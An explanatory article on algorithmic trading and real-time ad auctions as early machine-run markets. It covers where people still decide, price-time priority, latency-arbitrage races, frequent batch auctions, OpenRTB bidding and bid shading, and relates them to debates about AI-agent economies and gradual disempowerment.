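# Algorithmic trading and real-time ad auctions as early machine-run markets

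## Markets that need no person for each transaction

Algorithmic trading and real-time ad auctions are markets in which computer programs buy from and sell to one another, while people set the terms beforehand and monitor from a distance. In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders for shares and other securities. Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of ad space, by auction or by preset deal. Its best-known form is real-time bidding (RTB), in which programs auction a single ad view while the page or app is still loading. Both markets developed well before today's AI systems, and researchers who try to picture an economy full of AI agents now compare it to them.

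A pension fund that wants to buy 50,000 shares in a company might pass the order to its broker, whose program cuts it into hundreds of smaller orders and sends them out over the afternoon. The exchange's computer matches one of these, for 100 shares, with an offer to sell that another firm's program posted a moment earlier and would have withdrawn a moment later. Nobody at the fund, the broker or the selling firm knew about that trade before it took place, and probably nobody will ever look at it on its own. A person could not keep up with these programs. *Quantifying high frequency trading arms race* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that programs race each other to the same opportunity about once a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of large London-listed companies, and that the races most often last 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

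An ad sale starts when a person opens a news article on a phone. The publisher's software sends possible bidders a bid request, a message that describes the ad view and the viewer. Programs acting for, say, a shoe company, a bank and a games studio each compute what the view is worth to their client and return a price, and the winner's ad appears. *The longest second* (MacKenzie, Caliskan and Rommerskirchen, 2023) puts the whole sequence at around a second. The reader triggers the sale but takes no part in it, and nobody at the shoe company knows it happened.

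In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to form a new layer of the economy, where they transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. The two sales above already fit most of that description. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this for trading, writing that the agent economy is not the only one that runs faster than people can react. If such markets already exist, what is new about an economy of AI agents?

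### Where a person may still decide

A machine-run market is one in which programs, not people, decide individual transactions. "Decide" here means only that the program's calculation determines whether a sale happens and on what terms. It does not imply that the program understands or wants anything.

European securities law offers a workable test. The directive known as MiFID II, as quoted by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2022), defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm determines parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. A program that only forwards a finished order to an exchange does not qualify. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) includes firms where a trader must approve each order before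 it goes out, because the algorithm has still determined the parameters. The legal category is therefore somewhat wider than the machine-run market, since it covers trades that a person had to approve. Such approval means less as the pace rises, because someone who approves hundreds of orders an hour is hardly deciding each of them.

Contract law has long allowed automated sales. Under a 1999 Maine statute, *§9414. Automated transaction*, two parties' programs can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did.

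The single transaction is only one of five places, or decision levels, where a person may decide something about a market:

- **Purpose and capital:** what the activity is for, and whose money it puts at risk.
- **Strategy:** the method for pursuing that purpose, such as which shares to trade on what signals, or which viewers to pay for.
- **Limits:** the bounds that no transaction may cross, such as a maximum order size or a daily budget.
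- **The single transaction:** whether this sale happens, now, at this price.
- **Halting or reversal:** stopping the activity while it runs, or undoing sales that have gone through.

Four familiar arrangements show how separate these levels are. One is a high-frequency trading (HFT) firm, which trades by algorithm, profits from very fast reactions and holds positions briefly. The *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the SEC, the American securities regulator, lists typical traits of HFT rather than defining it precisely: very fast programs, computers placed next to the exchange's own, short holding times, many orders cancelled soon after submission, and few positions left open overnight. Many HFT firms work as market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices.

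| Level | Vending machine | Standing bank order | HFT firm | Ad campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and capital | Owner invests to earn money | Tenant wants the rent paid | Owners risk the firm's capital | Company funds a campaign to sell shoes |
| Strategy | Owner picks products and prices | Tenant fixes payee, sum and date | Staff write it, or a model learns it | Staff choose the audience; a program values each view |
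| Limits | Stock in the machine | Account balance | Caps on order size, price and message rate | Budget, region, hours |
| Single transaction | Customer chooses, machine delivers | Bank's computer pays, with nothing left to choose | Program | Program |
| Halting or reversal | Owner unplugs it or refunds | Tenant cancels | Staff or exchange stop the trading | Staff pause it; nobody can unshow an ad |

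A vending machine automates only the seller's side, because a person decides on each purchase. Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* has one clause for contracts between two programs and another for contracts between a program and an individual, which is roughly the difference between an ad auction and a vending machine. The tenant's standing order moves money with no person present, but no program decides anything, because the tenant settled every term in advance. Of these examples, only the HFT firm and the ad campaign take part in machine-run markets. People still set the purpose, the limits and at least part of the strategy for both, and can stop either one.

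ESMA requires trading firms to install hard blocks, which stop any order above a set price, value or volume. Risk and compliance staff help set the thresholds, and traders may not override them on their own. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which have lower thresholds and alert a trader, who must actively dismiss the warning. Soft blocks in effect bring a person back into individual transactions, but only for unusual orders. Ad buyers also set limits in advance. According to Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)*, a buyer specifies the region, language, time of day and maximum number of bid requests per second before its system receives any requests.

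The two standard devices for halting trading are the kill switch, which immediately cuts off a program or a class of programs, and the circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. Where a firm rents its trading software from a supplier, ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend the software without the supplier's consent. Some researchers would apply these devices to AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that would respond to events such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions between agents. The responses would range in severity from raising the cost of transacting for the fastest agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

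Taking people out of individual transactions doesn't determine whether they keep control at other levels, but it does affect what they can do there. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when systems make thousands of decisions in an instant, people often cannot oversee them in real time and have to put safeguards in place beforehand. Faster transactions therefore make preset limits more important. They also mean that programs have to take the first step in halting activity, since a circuit breaker that waited for a phone call would usually come too late. A person may have formal authority to intervene but be unable to use it in the time available.

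### Three kinds of program

The programs in these markets acquired their behavior in different ways, which directly affects who makes decisions at the strategy level.

When a trading program runs on hand-written rules, people have written every instruction it follows, though not necessarily with the result in mind. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* describes how such programs came about from the early 2000s. A trader studied the market and formed an idea, and programmers turned it into if-then instructions. For example, if demand for a share suddenly rises, the program buys it, then sells it seconds or microseconds later if the price has gone up. The gain on each trade is tiny, but the program repeats the trade thousands of times a minute.

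For models learned from data for one task, people design the learning system and select and clean the market data, but the training process produces the strategy for what to buy or sell, when, and how much. ScienceNordic dates the spread of these systems in trading to the mid-2010s. Firms try to contain them with tight controls, such as limits on how much they may invest. The right limits are hard to set because the developers of a large neural network often cannot work out why it makes a particular trade. Firms still commonly place hand-written limits around a learned strategy, so a single trading system often contains both hand-written and learned programs.

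A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that takes chains of actions toward a goal stated in words. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, borrow an example of such a goal from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Given little more than that goal and the capital, the agent would have to find out what sells, line up suppliers, set prices, and enter into contracts. A bidding model, by contrast, can only return a price for an ad view. Tomašev and colleagues call agents "flexible" capital because the same agent could move between quite different kinds of work, whereas earlier inventions raised productivity in one or a few narrow domains at a time.

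The distinction between the first two kinds matters because the older markets no longer run on rules alone, as trading more or less did in 2005. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a book by Christian Borch that draws on more than 200 interviews, describes firms that now build models which generate the trading strategies themselves. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing its algorithm again, and it warns that many small recalibrations may add up to a large, untested change in behaviour. In advertising, Google was offering bids set by machine learning by 2017, under the name Smart Bidding. It is harder to establish how large a share of either market learned models handle. But comparing language-model agents with if-then rules uses the weakest version of the older technology,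 which makes the agents look newer than they are.

### The argument to be tested

The comparison matters most in the debate about gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over society without a sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces them in its institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to run. AI could weaken both influences. When discussing the economy, they mention trading algorithms only in passing, among a small number of choices that people have already delegated.

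Someone who knows the older markets might reply that the process has been under way for years, and that the evidence lies in stock exchanges and ad auctions. Spelled out, the reply is an argument with three premises and a conclusion, which is itself open to dispute and counts here as the fourth premise:

1. Algorithmic trading and real-time ad auctions run without people at the level of the single transaction.
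2. The volume of these transactions shows that people have already handed over a great deal.
3. Language-model agents add little that is new in kind.
4. So the older markets are the real precedent for gradual disempowerment.

The first premise looks like the safest, and ESMA now calls professional trading without algorithms an exception. But whether it holds depends partly on what counts as one transaction. The pension fund's program chose the time and size of each small order, after a person had decided to buy 50,000 shares. The program handled each transaction without a person if the small orders count separately, but a person still made the decision if the whole purchase counts as one.

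MacKenzie and colleagues speak of billions of ad auctions a day, though they note that no reliable estimate of the exact number exists. There is a dispute over what such numbers measure. Two market-making programs can pass the same shares back and forth all day, and every pass adds to trading volume. Another measure is final demand, which is what the people whom a chain of transactions ultimately serves want, such as a pension or a pair of shoes. A market could leave every transaction to programs and still serve final demand, or it could gradually stop serving it while the volume stayed the same.

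The third premise is stronger than the phrase "rule-based" suggests, since learned models have already taken over part of the strategy level in some trading firms. The range of things a language-model agent may do on one instruction counts against it. Another worry is correlated behaviour, where many agents make the same move because they share models, data or instructions. Hadfield and Koh observe that mistakes by AI shoppers would do little harm to prices if each shopper had little effect on the market and the mistakes were independent and cancelled out. But agents that run on the same few language models may not err independently. Trading programs can also crowd into the same move, however, so it still has to be shown that agents would differ from them in this respect and not just be more numerous.

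In the conclusion, "precedent" can mean an early instance of the same process, so that disempowerment has already begun to a small degree, or a similar case worth studying for how it fails and who repairs it. Tomašev and colleagues use high-frequency trading in the second sense when they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, as a warning for agent markets. One can accept the second meaning and reject the first. Neither meaning settles whether the precedent should worry anyone. That depends on whether people, who gave up control of individual transactions in both markets, kept effective control at the other four levels, which is a question that needs evidence.

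## How automated trading works

Most large stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of everyone's standing offers to trade. A limit order names a share, a quantity, a direction (buy or sell) and the worst price the sender will accept. Here is a small book for one share, with prices in dollars:

| Sender | Side | Price | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm C | Sell | 100.03 | 400 | 10:00:01 |
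| Firm B | Sell | 100.02 | 200 | 10:00:04 |
| Firm A | Sell | 100.02 | 100 | 10:00:02 |
| Firm A | Buy | 100.00 | 100 | 10:00:02 |
| Firm D | Buy | 99.99 | 500 | 10:00:00 |

A bid is an order to buy, and an offer is an order to sell. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, two cents here, is the spread. Suppose someone sends an order to buy 150 shares at up to 100.02. The exchange fills it with Firm A's 100 shares and 50 of Firm B's, because the two firms quote the same price and Firm A's order came first. Firm C sells nothing because its price is higher. This rule, called price-time priority, fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first. A bid at 100.01 would match no offer, so it would join the book as the new best bid.

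A computer called the matching engine applies these rules. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) guess that most computer science undergraduates could program a basic version after a semester or two. The hard part is running it very fast with practically no downtime. Messages from traders first pass through gateways, which check them for errors and excessive risk, and then through a sequencer, which puts all messages about the same share into a single queue. The matching engine processes them one at a time, so one has to go first even if a million arrive at the same instant. This is the reason for much of the industry's spending on speed.

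### From a pension fund to a market maker

The pension fund from the opening example wants 50,000 shares. The book above has only 700 for sale, so a single order for the whole amount would buy those and then wait, in plain view, for more. Other traders would see the large order and raise their prices. To avoid this, the broker's program, called an execution algorithm, splits the order up. Buying 100 shares at a time takes 500 trades, or one about every 29 seconds over four hours. People choose the instructions, such as finishing by the close or staying near the afternoon's average price. For each lot, the program chooses whether to pay 100.02 at once or bid 100.00 and wait in the queue. Waiting saves two cents a share, or $1,000 on the whole order, if sellers turn up before the price rises.

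Say the program buys one lot of 100 shares at 100.02. Price-time priority gives the sale to Firm A, a market maker. If Firm A can buy 100 shares back at its own bid of 100.00, it earns $2. If buyers keep coming, Firm A's program raises both its prices until some sellers appear. Nothing in that program depends on whether the company is a good long-term investment. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The War Among Algorithms*, points out that human market makers did the same job for centuries and charged more for it, partly because a few of them often dominated a market.

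Arbitrage programs compare prices for the same thing in different places, or for closely related things, and trade when the prices are out of line. Opportunities are plentiful because trading is scattered. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues for the same American shares. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, trace part of this scattering to legislation. New rules in the United States in 2005 and the European Union in 2007 ended the dominance of the old exchanges, and in Europe brokers and trading firms had to compare prices across the new venues. People could not do this efficiently by hand, so firms wrote programs for it.

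People in HFT firms mostly divide strategies differently, into "making" and "taking". A making program keeps bids and offers in the order book. A taking program waits until it calculates that a trade will probably make a profit, then buys or sells against someone else's standing order. Arbitrage is usually taking, and so is a bet that a share will rise over the next few seconds. The categories overlap, because a fast making program can also take by trading against a slower one's outdated offer.

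With execution algorithms, unlike other trading algorithms, a person chooses the purchase and the program carries it out. A market-making or arbitrage program selects the share and the quantity itself, within limits, and may buy and sell the same share many times in a day without anyone wanting to own it.

### The speed race

Firm A's program is offering 100 shares at 100.02, and the fair value is about 100.01. Then the price of share-index futures (contracts on the future level of a whole market) jumps in Chicago, and the fair value of this share rises to 100.10. Firm A's offer is now out of date, so its program sends a cancellation while other firms' programs send orders to buy. If one of those orders reaches the matching engine first, its sender pays 100.02 for shares worth 100.10 and gains 8 cents per share, or $8 in total, and Firm A loses the same amount. If the cancellation arrives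 first, nobody gains or loses.

Traders call this sniping or picking off, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency is the delay between an event and the response to it). Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that it results from the design of the exchange. Earlier theories attributed a market maker's losses to customers who knew something it did not. Here, everyone has the same news at the same moment, but someone still profits because the matching engine must put one message first.

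Suppose Firm A and four rivals are equally fast. Chance then decides whose message arrives first, so Firm A's cancellation wins one time in five and the firm loses $8 the other four times, an average loss of $6.40 per news event. Each rival also wins one time in five and gains an average of $1.60 per event.

Firm A has to recover its expected loss of $6.40 per news event from ordinary customers. A customer who buys 100 shares at 100.02 when they are worth 100.01 brings in $1, so the firm needs 6.4 such customers per event to break even. But it could instead stop offering shares and earn $1.60 per event as a sniper, so it will keep making a market only if customers pay it $8 per event in total. With ten firms instead of five, the expected loss is $7.20 and the sniper's share is $0.80, so customers still have to pay $8. If there are too few customers to supply that sum, the spread has to widen.

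If one rival buys a faster connection, it wins every race, and its expected gain rises from $1.60 to $8. The others have to match it or drop out. If they all match it, each firm again has a one-in-five chance of winning, but everybody's costs are higher. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by investing whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none did. Greater speed doesn't reduce the $8, so the model has no point at which the race should end.

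Firms spend the money mostly on shortening delays. They pay for co-location, placing their computers in the same building as the exchange's own. Many trading programs run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. It is faster than an ordinary processor but much less flexible. Between cities, microwave links have replaced fibre-optic cable because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. According to MacKenzie, this saves about two milliseconds (thousandths of a second) between Chicago and the New Jersey data centres that host American share trading, and the fastest links now differ by at most a microsecond (a millionth of a second). A 2019 essay in the London Review of Books names three competing firms on that route and three on the route between Frankfurt and London.

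Speed also helps a market maker when there is no news. It earns nothing until someone trades with it, and under price-time priority, orders at the same price are filled in the order they arrived. An order at the back of the queue is also more likely to still be waiting when the price moves against it.

Some people who build this equipment doubt its worth. One engineer described to MacKenzie "people with extended training that spend night and day shaving nanoseconds" and wondered what else they could do with their brains.

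### Counting the races

For years nobody knew how much sniping took place, because ordinary market data contain only orders that changed the book. They omit snipers who arrived too late, and a race cannot be identified without its losers. The exchange does, however, send the loser a rejection message. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, obtained those messages from the London Stock Exchange through the regulator's legal powers. Their data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, timed to the microsecond.

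The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded while at least one failed. The messages also had to be too close together for the second participant to be reacting to the first. To set this limit, the researchers added the time the exchange took to answer the first message to the fastest reaction they had observed from any trader, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds. Messages closer together than this had to be responses to the same outside event.

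The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. Together they lasted 0.043 seconds, yet they accounted for about a fifth of all trading. An average race was worth only about £2, and in about 20% of races the winner's position showed a loss one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than a competing one but passed through a faster gateway.

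The average race had about three participants, so if all were equally fast, as the simplest version of the model assumes, market makers should have withdrawn their offers in time in roughly a third of races. They did so in about a tenth. The likely reason is that many offers belong to slower firms. Participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races but did only about 20% of the sniping. Much of the money therefore moved from slower firms to faster ones.

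Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in share markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolated from nine weeks of data from a single London exchange, so their counts for London are much more reliable than the worldwide total. The counts are more than a decade old, but they show that races exist on a large scale, which an HFT lobbyist had called a myth.

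### Auctions as a remedy

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would remove the reward for being faster instead of restricting speed. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and matches them at the one price where supply meets demand.

In the example, Firm A's program would have the rest of the interval to cancel its offer. If it failed to, the four rivals would all bid in the same auction. A bid of 100.05 loses to one of 100.06, and the competition pushes the price toward 100.10, so Firm A sells at nearly the fair value and the $8 mostly disappears. Speed would still help if the news came just before an auction closed, but for a firm 10 microseconds ahead of the others, that happens with one news event in 10,000.

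The main objection concerns price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, stresses that no transaction price can form between auctions, and that traders in a hurry have to wait half an interval on average. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which can hardly matter to a pension fund. It may matter to arbitrage programs, and Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) argues that their real-time trading keeps the prices of related securities in line. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a stake in the present system.

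Taiwan offers evidence from a real exchange, although the change there was in the opposite direction. In March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared its 100 largest companies with Korean shares, because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic. Market makers lost more to better-timed orders after the switch, as Budish and colleagues would predict, and trading costs rose for the busiest shares. For the less busy ones, savings elsewhere cancelled out the increase. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less on others. Aldridge cites a later study by Lee and colleagues (2026), which found that continuous trading improved both liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and price accuracy for small and medium-sized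 companies, but that individual investors in the smaller shares lost more.

The two studies are compatible, since they mostly concern different companies. But neither tests the actual proposal, because five seconds is fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. Zhang and Ibikunle (2023) come closer, with auctions less than a second apart. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) reports that these auctions reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders but widened the spread relative to the share price. This is evidence against the model, which predicts narrower spreads. By contrast, Jagannathan (2020), in *On frequent batch auctions for stocks*, fed the same sequence of orders into one-second auctions and got nearly the same trades and prices as in continuous trading. However, a replay of old orders can't show how traders would behave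 under new rules.

Exchanges have mostly not adopted frequent batch auctions. Many European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but in an ESMA review cited by Aldridge, 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from another market. In the United States, rules that tie together the prices of many exchanges are a further obstacle, and Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a modified design to address it in *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*. Some exchanges have tried speed bumps instead. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Others delay only the programs that trade against existing orders, typically by about three milliseconds, and MacKenzie reports that regulators often see this as unfair to one class of trader.

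Incentives probably explain more of the reluctance than the mixed evidence does. Trading volume in Taiwan rose after the switch, and exchanges earn more when volume rises. They also charge high fees for co-location and fast data. A single HFT firm that slowed down would lose the race without ending it, and the exchanges that could end it make money from it. Regulators could also act, but they have not reached a common view.

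### What the people do

The people in HFT firms are easy to overlook. MacKenzie has studied them for more than a decade, and a Cato Institute review of his book on the subject counts 337 interviews with founders, employees, suppliers and regulators. Lange and colleagues also argue for studying these firms from the inside, and warn against attributing all agency to algorithms that "are not that sophisticated". Interviews can establish who does which job, but they are less useful for showing how often anyone overrules a program, and neither work counts how often this happens.

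Human owners still decide what capital to risk and whether to specialise in making or taking. A few employees treat the choice between making and taking as a moral one. One told MacKenzie that he preferred to work for makers because he saw an "inherent evil" in takers, though most of the people MacKenzie met did not share this view.

Most of the staff work on strategy. According to *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, from the trading firm Jane Street, the firm's researchers, engineers and traders sit a few feet apart, train models together and study the trades those models have made. Automation has also changed who influences decisions. Lange and colleagues cite research on power struggles inside trading firms, involving IT staff and the mathematicians known as quants, among others. A firm can thus keep people working on strategy while the traders who used to make the decisions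 lose influence to the people who build the systems.

Trading firms set their own limits on automated trading, and exchanges run risk checks in their gateways. Fees can also act as limits. In 2015 the London Stock Exchange charged five pence per message to anyone who sent at least 500 orders for each trade, though few firms ever triggered the charge.

No person takes part in the individual transaction, so Lange and colleagues ask what responsibility means for an operator when a program acts on his behalf in a place he cannot access. In practice, the authorities have looked for the person behind the program. They accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of misleading the market about his intentions by using a computer to place fake orders and cancel them before they could trade. This approach works when someone intended the result, but it is harder to apply when a program does damage that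 nobody intended. Lange and colleagues write that operators often "lose grip on their tools".

People can also halt a program, but usually only after it has made a bad trade, because the trade is over before anyone sees it. For example, a trader who reviews the day's results can withdraw a strategy that loses money.

### Learned models and the "rule-based" label

Trading firms now commonly use machine learning. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, presented at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum in June, Adrian (2026) described the high-frequency strategies in liquid markets as "heavily using machine learning". Hudson River Trading describes deep learning as "core to our trading" in *Machine Learning at HRT* and says it committed to the technique more than a decade ago. Jane Street uses neural networks to drive its trading strategies, some of which must produce an answer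 in under a microsecond, and owns tens of thousands of high-end graphics processors.

Both firms wrote these pages to attract recruits, so they have reason to sound advanced, but the pages are consistent with Adrian and with the interviews behind Borch's book. None of these sources gives the share of trades that come from learned models, and firms may need little machine learning to use the signals in the fastest races. MacKenzie found these signals "surprisingly simple", like the move in Chicago futures that started the race in the example.

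The label "rule-based" fits only some parts of the system. It fits a cap on order size and the matching engine, which applies price-time priority exactly as its programmers wrote it. It does not fit a neural network that predicts the next price movement, because nobody wrote the rule the network applies. A trained network is mechanical in that it gives the same output for the same input until someone retrains it, but staff have to keep revising it as the market changes. Jane Street describes market data as shifting with pandemics, elections and new regulations, and in response to the firm's own trades.

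Staff who develop trading strategies are starting to use language models. Adrian expects generative AI to speed up the coding of strategies and their testing on past data, so that firms can take a strategy from design to market, and withdraw it, more quickly. Trading has long been too fast for people to decide on single trades, and most people in these firms now work on strategies instead. Faster development would put some of the same time pressure on that work.

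## How real-time ad auctions work

An ad auction takes a few tenths of a second, which is slow by the standards of a stock exchange, but it only has to finish before the reader scrolls past the empty space or leaves. It also involves more companies. A publisher uses an ad server, the program that makes the final choice of ad and delivers it, and usually several supply-side platforms (SSPs), which sell ad views for many publishers. Demand-side platforms (DSPs) bid for many advertisers, and an ad exchange runs the auction between the two sides. SSPs in effect run exchanges of their own, so one company often does both jobs.

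### One page view, step by step

When the reader in the opening example taps on a news article, code in the page requests bids for the empty ad slot from the publisher's SSPs and starts a timer. Each SSP's exchange sends a bid request to the DSPs it works with. Each DSP's program checks which of its clients might want the view, then returns a price and an ad, or declines. The exchange picks the best bid and passes it back. The publisher's ad server compares this bid with bids from elsewhere and with any deals the publisher has made directly with advertisers, and the winning ad appears. MacKenzie's *Blink, Bid, Buy* (2022) reports that on a fast connection, the article appears in a second or two and the ad slots usually stay empty for a couple more seconds.

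Most of these messages follow OpenRTB, a standard from the industry body IAB Tech Lab. The *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) requires a bid request to include only an identification number and a description of at least one ad slot. A bidder could hardly price a particular view from that, so the standard also has optional fields for the page's address, the search that led the reader there, the device, its location, and facts about the reader from outside data companies. Sending these details to many companies at once raises privacy problems.

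In other fields, the publisher can set a minimum price and list the advertisers or kinds of product it refuses. Staff make these choices once, and software applies them to every auction.

The request also carries a deadline in a field named tmax, the number of milliseconds within which a bid must arrive, including travel time over the internet. Each exchange chooses the limit under OpenRTB. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* gives a typical range of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, and Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers* sets a minimum of 100. Some requests pass through several exchanges. Under IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB Version 3.0* (2020), each exchange should pass on a shorter limit than it received so that bids return in time. The publisher controls the outer limit, and Prebid, a free program that many publishers use to collect bids, comes with recommended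 settings for it.

| Step | Who sets the limit | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Page collects bids | Publisher | 1,000 ms or less, on Prebid's advice |
| Publisher's server collects bids, if it has one | Publisher | About 50–75% of the page's limit, according to Prebid |
| Exchange forwards a request to another exchange or a DSP | The company that sent it | The limit received, minus the exchange's own delay |
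| DSP returns a bid | Exchange, through tmax | 80–1,000 ms at Google |
| Exchange picks a winner | No separate limit in OpenRTB | Whatever remains of the page's limit |
| Page calls the ad server if bidding has stalled | Publisher | 3,000 ms or less, on Prebid's advice |
| Ad appears | Exchange, as advice to bidders | A stated number of seconds after the auction |

Exchanges discard late bids. Google requires 85% of a bidder's responses to arrive on time and sends fewer requests to bidders that repeatedly fall short. The trade publication PPC Land cites an Amazon estimate that most auctions must finish within 200 to 300 milliseconds. It also reports that in April 2026 a DSP called Bedrock Platform ran its bidding program inside Index Exchange's own infrastructure, where the program has under five milliseconds to run. This resembles the co-location of trading firms, but an early ad bid has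 no priority over a later one, so the benefit to the DSP is avoiding missed deadlines.

After the auction, the exchange notifies the winning DSP's pricing program that its bid was high enough. It sends a separate billing notice once the advertiser owes money, for instance when the ad has loaded. Losing bidders may also receive a notice with the reason they lost. Bidding programs use this feedback to adjust later bids.

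### Putting a price on a view

Suppose a sale is worth $40 to the shoe company, after the cost of making the shoes but before the cost of advertising. The most it can pay for a view without expecting a loss is:

*value of a sale × predicted chance that this view leads to one*

If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the view is worth $40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 cents. The industry quotes prices per thousand views, so the bid is $4. Real prices can be close to this. MacKenzie and colleagues recorded a winning bid of $3.34 per thousand views, so showing MacKenzie one ad cost about a third of a cent.

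*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) splits the prediction into the chance that the reader clicks and the chance that a click leads to a sale. If 1 reader in 200 clicks and 1 click in 50 leads to a sale, the bid per thousand views is $40 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1,000, which is again $4. The split helps because clicks are much more common than sales, so a model has more examples to learn from.

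People at the shoe company choose the $40. Learned models usually estimate the two chances separately for each view, so two readers of the same article can have very different prices. If the models overestimate the chance of a sale and the true chance is 1 in 20,000, the company pays $80 in advertising for each $40 sale. As Chen points out, an advertiser who pays only for completed sales shifts this risk to the platform.

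Large platforms such as Google, Meta and LinkedIn also sell space on their own services through their own systems, which rank advertisers by a similar calculation. An offer of $2 per click with a predicted click rate of 1 in 1,000 counts as $2 per thousand views. It loses to an offer of $1 per click with a predicted rate of 1 in 250, which counts as $4. Because the platform's own model predicts the click rates, an advertiser can lose to a lower offer without being able to check why.

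### What the winner pays

Suppose the shoe company values the view at $4 per thousand and bids that amount, while the bank bids $2.50. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the next-highest bid, so the shoe company pays $2.50 and gains $1.50. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the shoe company pays $4 and gains nothing.

Under the second-price rule, the shoe company does best by bidding the full $4 that the view is worth to it. A lower bid might lose the view and would not reduce the price, which is set by the bank's bid. A higher bid would change the outcome only if the bank had bid more than $4, and then the shoe company would overpay.

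The first-price rule rewards bid shading, which means bidding below value. The right amount depends on what others are likely to bid. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $5:

| Bid per thousand | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | 60% | $1 | $0.60 |
| $2 | 40% | $2 | $0.80 |
| $1 | 20% | $3 | $0.60 |

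The shoe company's best bid is $2. It loses this auction to the bank's $2.50, even though the company would have gained by paying $2.51. But over many auctions, losing ones like this costs the company less than routinely bidding too much.

In practice nobody knows the spread of rival bids, so a program has to estimate it. In *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020) describe the system Verizon Media used to bid for advertisers. They trained a model on a week of past auctions, typically more than a billion bid requests, to predict the chance of winning at each price. For every new view, the program searches for the bid with the highest expected gain in fewer than ten steps. They report that shading cut the price per view to about 55% of the unshaded price.

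Selling platforms, including Google, also introduced shading services, even though lower bids reduce their revenue. Pan and colleagues tried one such service and found that it mostly left bids at about 90% of their original level. They suspect it was designed to keep prices high without driving advertisers away. They were comparing it with their own product, but selling platforms do have less incentive to lower bids than advertisers do.

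According to *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021), Google moved to first-price auctions in 2019. Pan and colleagues write that almost all major display-ad auctions had switched by 2020. The change made it harder for people to set bids themselves, because someone who knows what a view is worth can bid sensibly under second-price rules, but under first-price rules they must also forecast what rival programs will do.

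### Header bidding

Second-price auctions fell out of use partly because of header bidding, a way for publishers to collect bids from many exchanges at once. Header bidding was a response to Google's ownership of both an exchange and the best-known ad server. In the 1990s, publishers had sold ad space by personal negotiation. Their ad servers then offered the unsold space to middlemen one at a time, in a fixed order. Google acquired the best-known ad server when it completed its purchase of DoubleClick in 2008. It rebuilt the server to compare publishers' direct deals with live bids, but only from Google's own exchange, so a rival SSP could not enter a higher bid in real time.

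From about 2014, SSPs persuaded publishers to add code to the header, a normally invisible part of a web page. The code makes the reader's phone or laptop collect bids from SSPs before it contacts Google's ad server. Many of the people behind this technique described it to MacKenzie and colleagues as a "hack". Google's ad server had no direct way to represent an outside bid, so publishers' staff created a separate campaign entry for every possible price, producing thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of entries. If the best outside bid was $3.34, the entry for that price represented it, and Google's exchange had to offer more to win.

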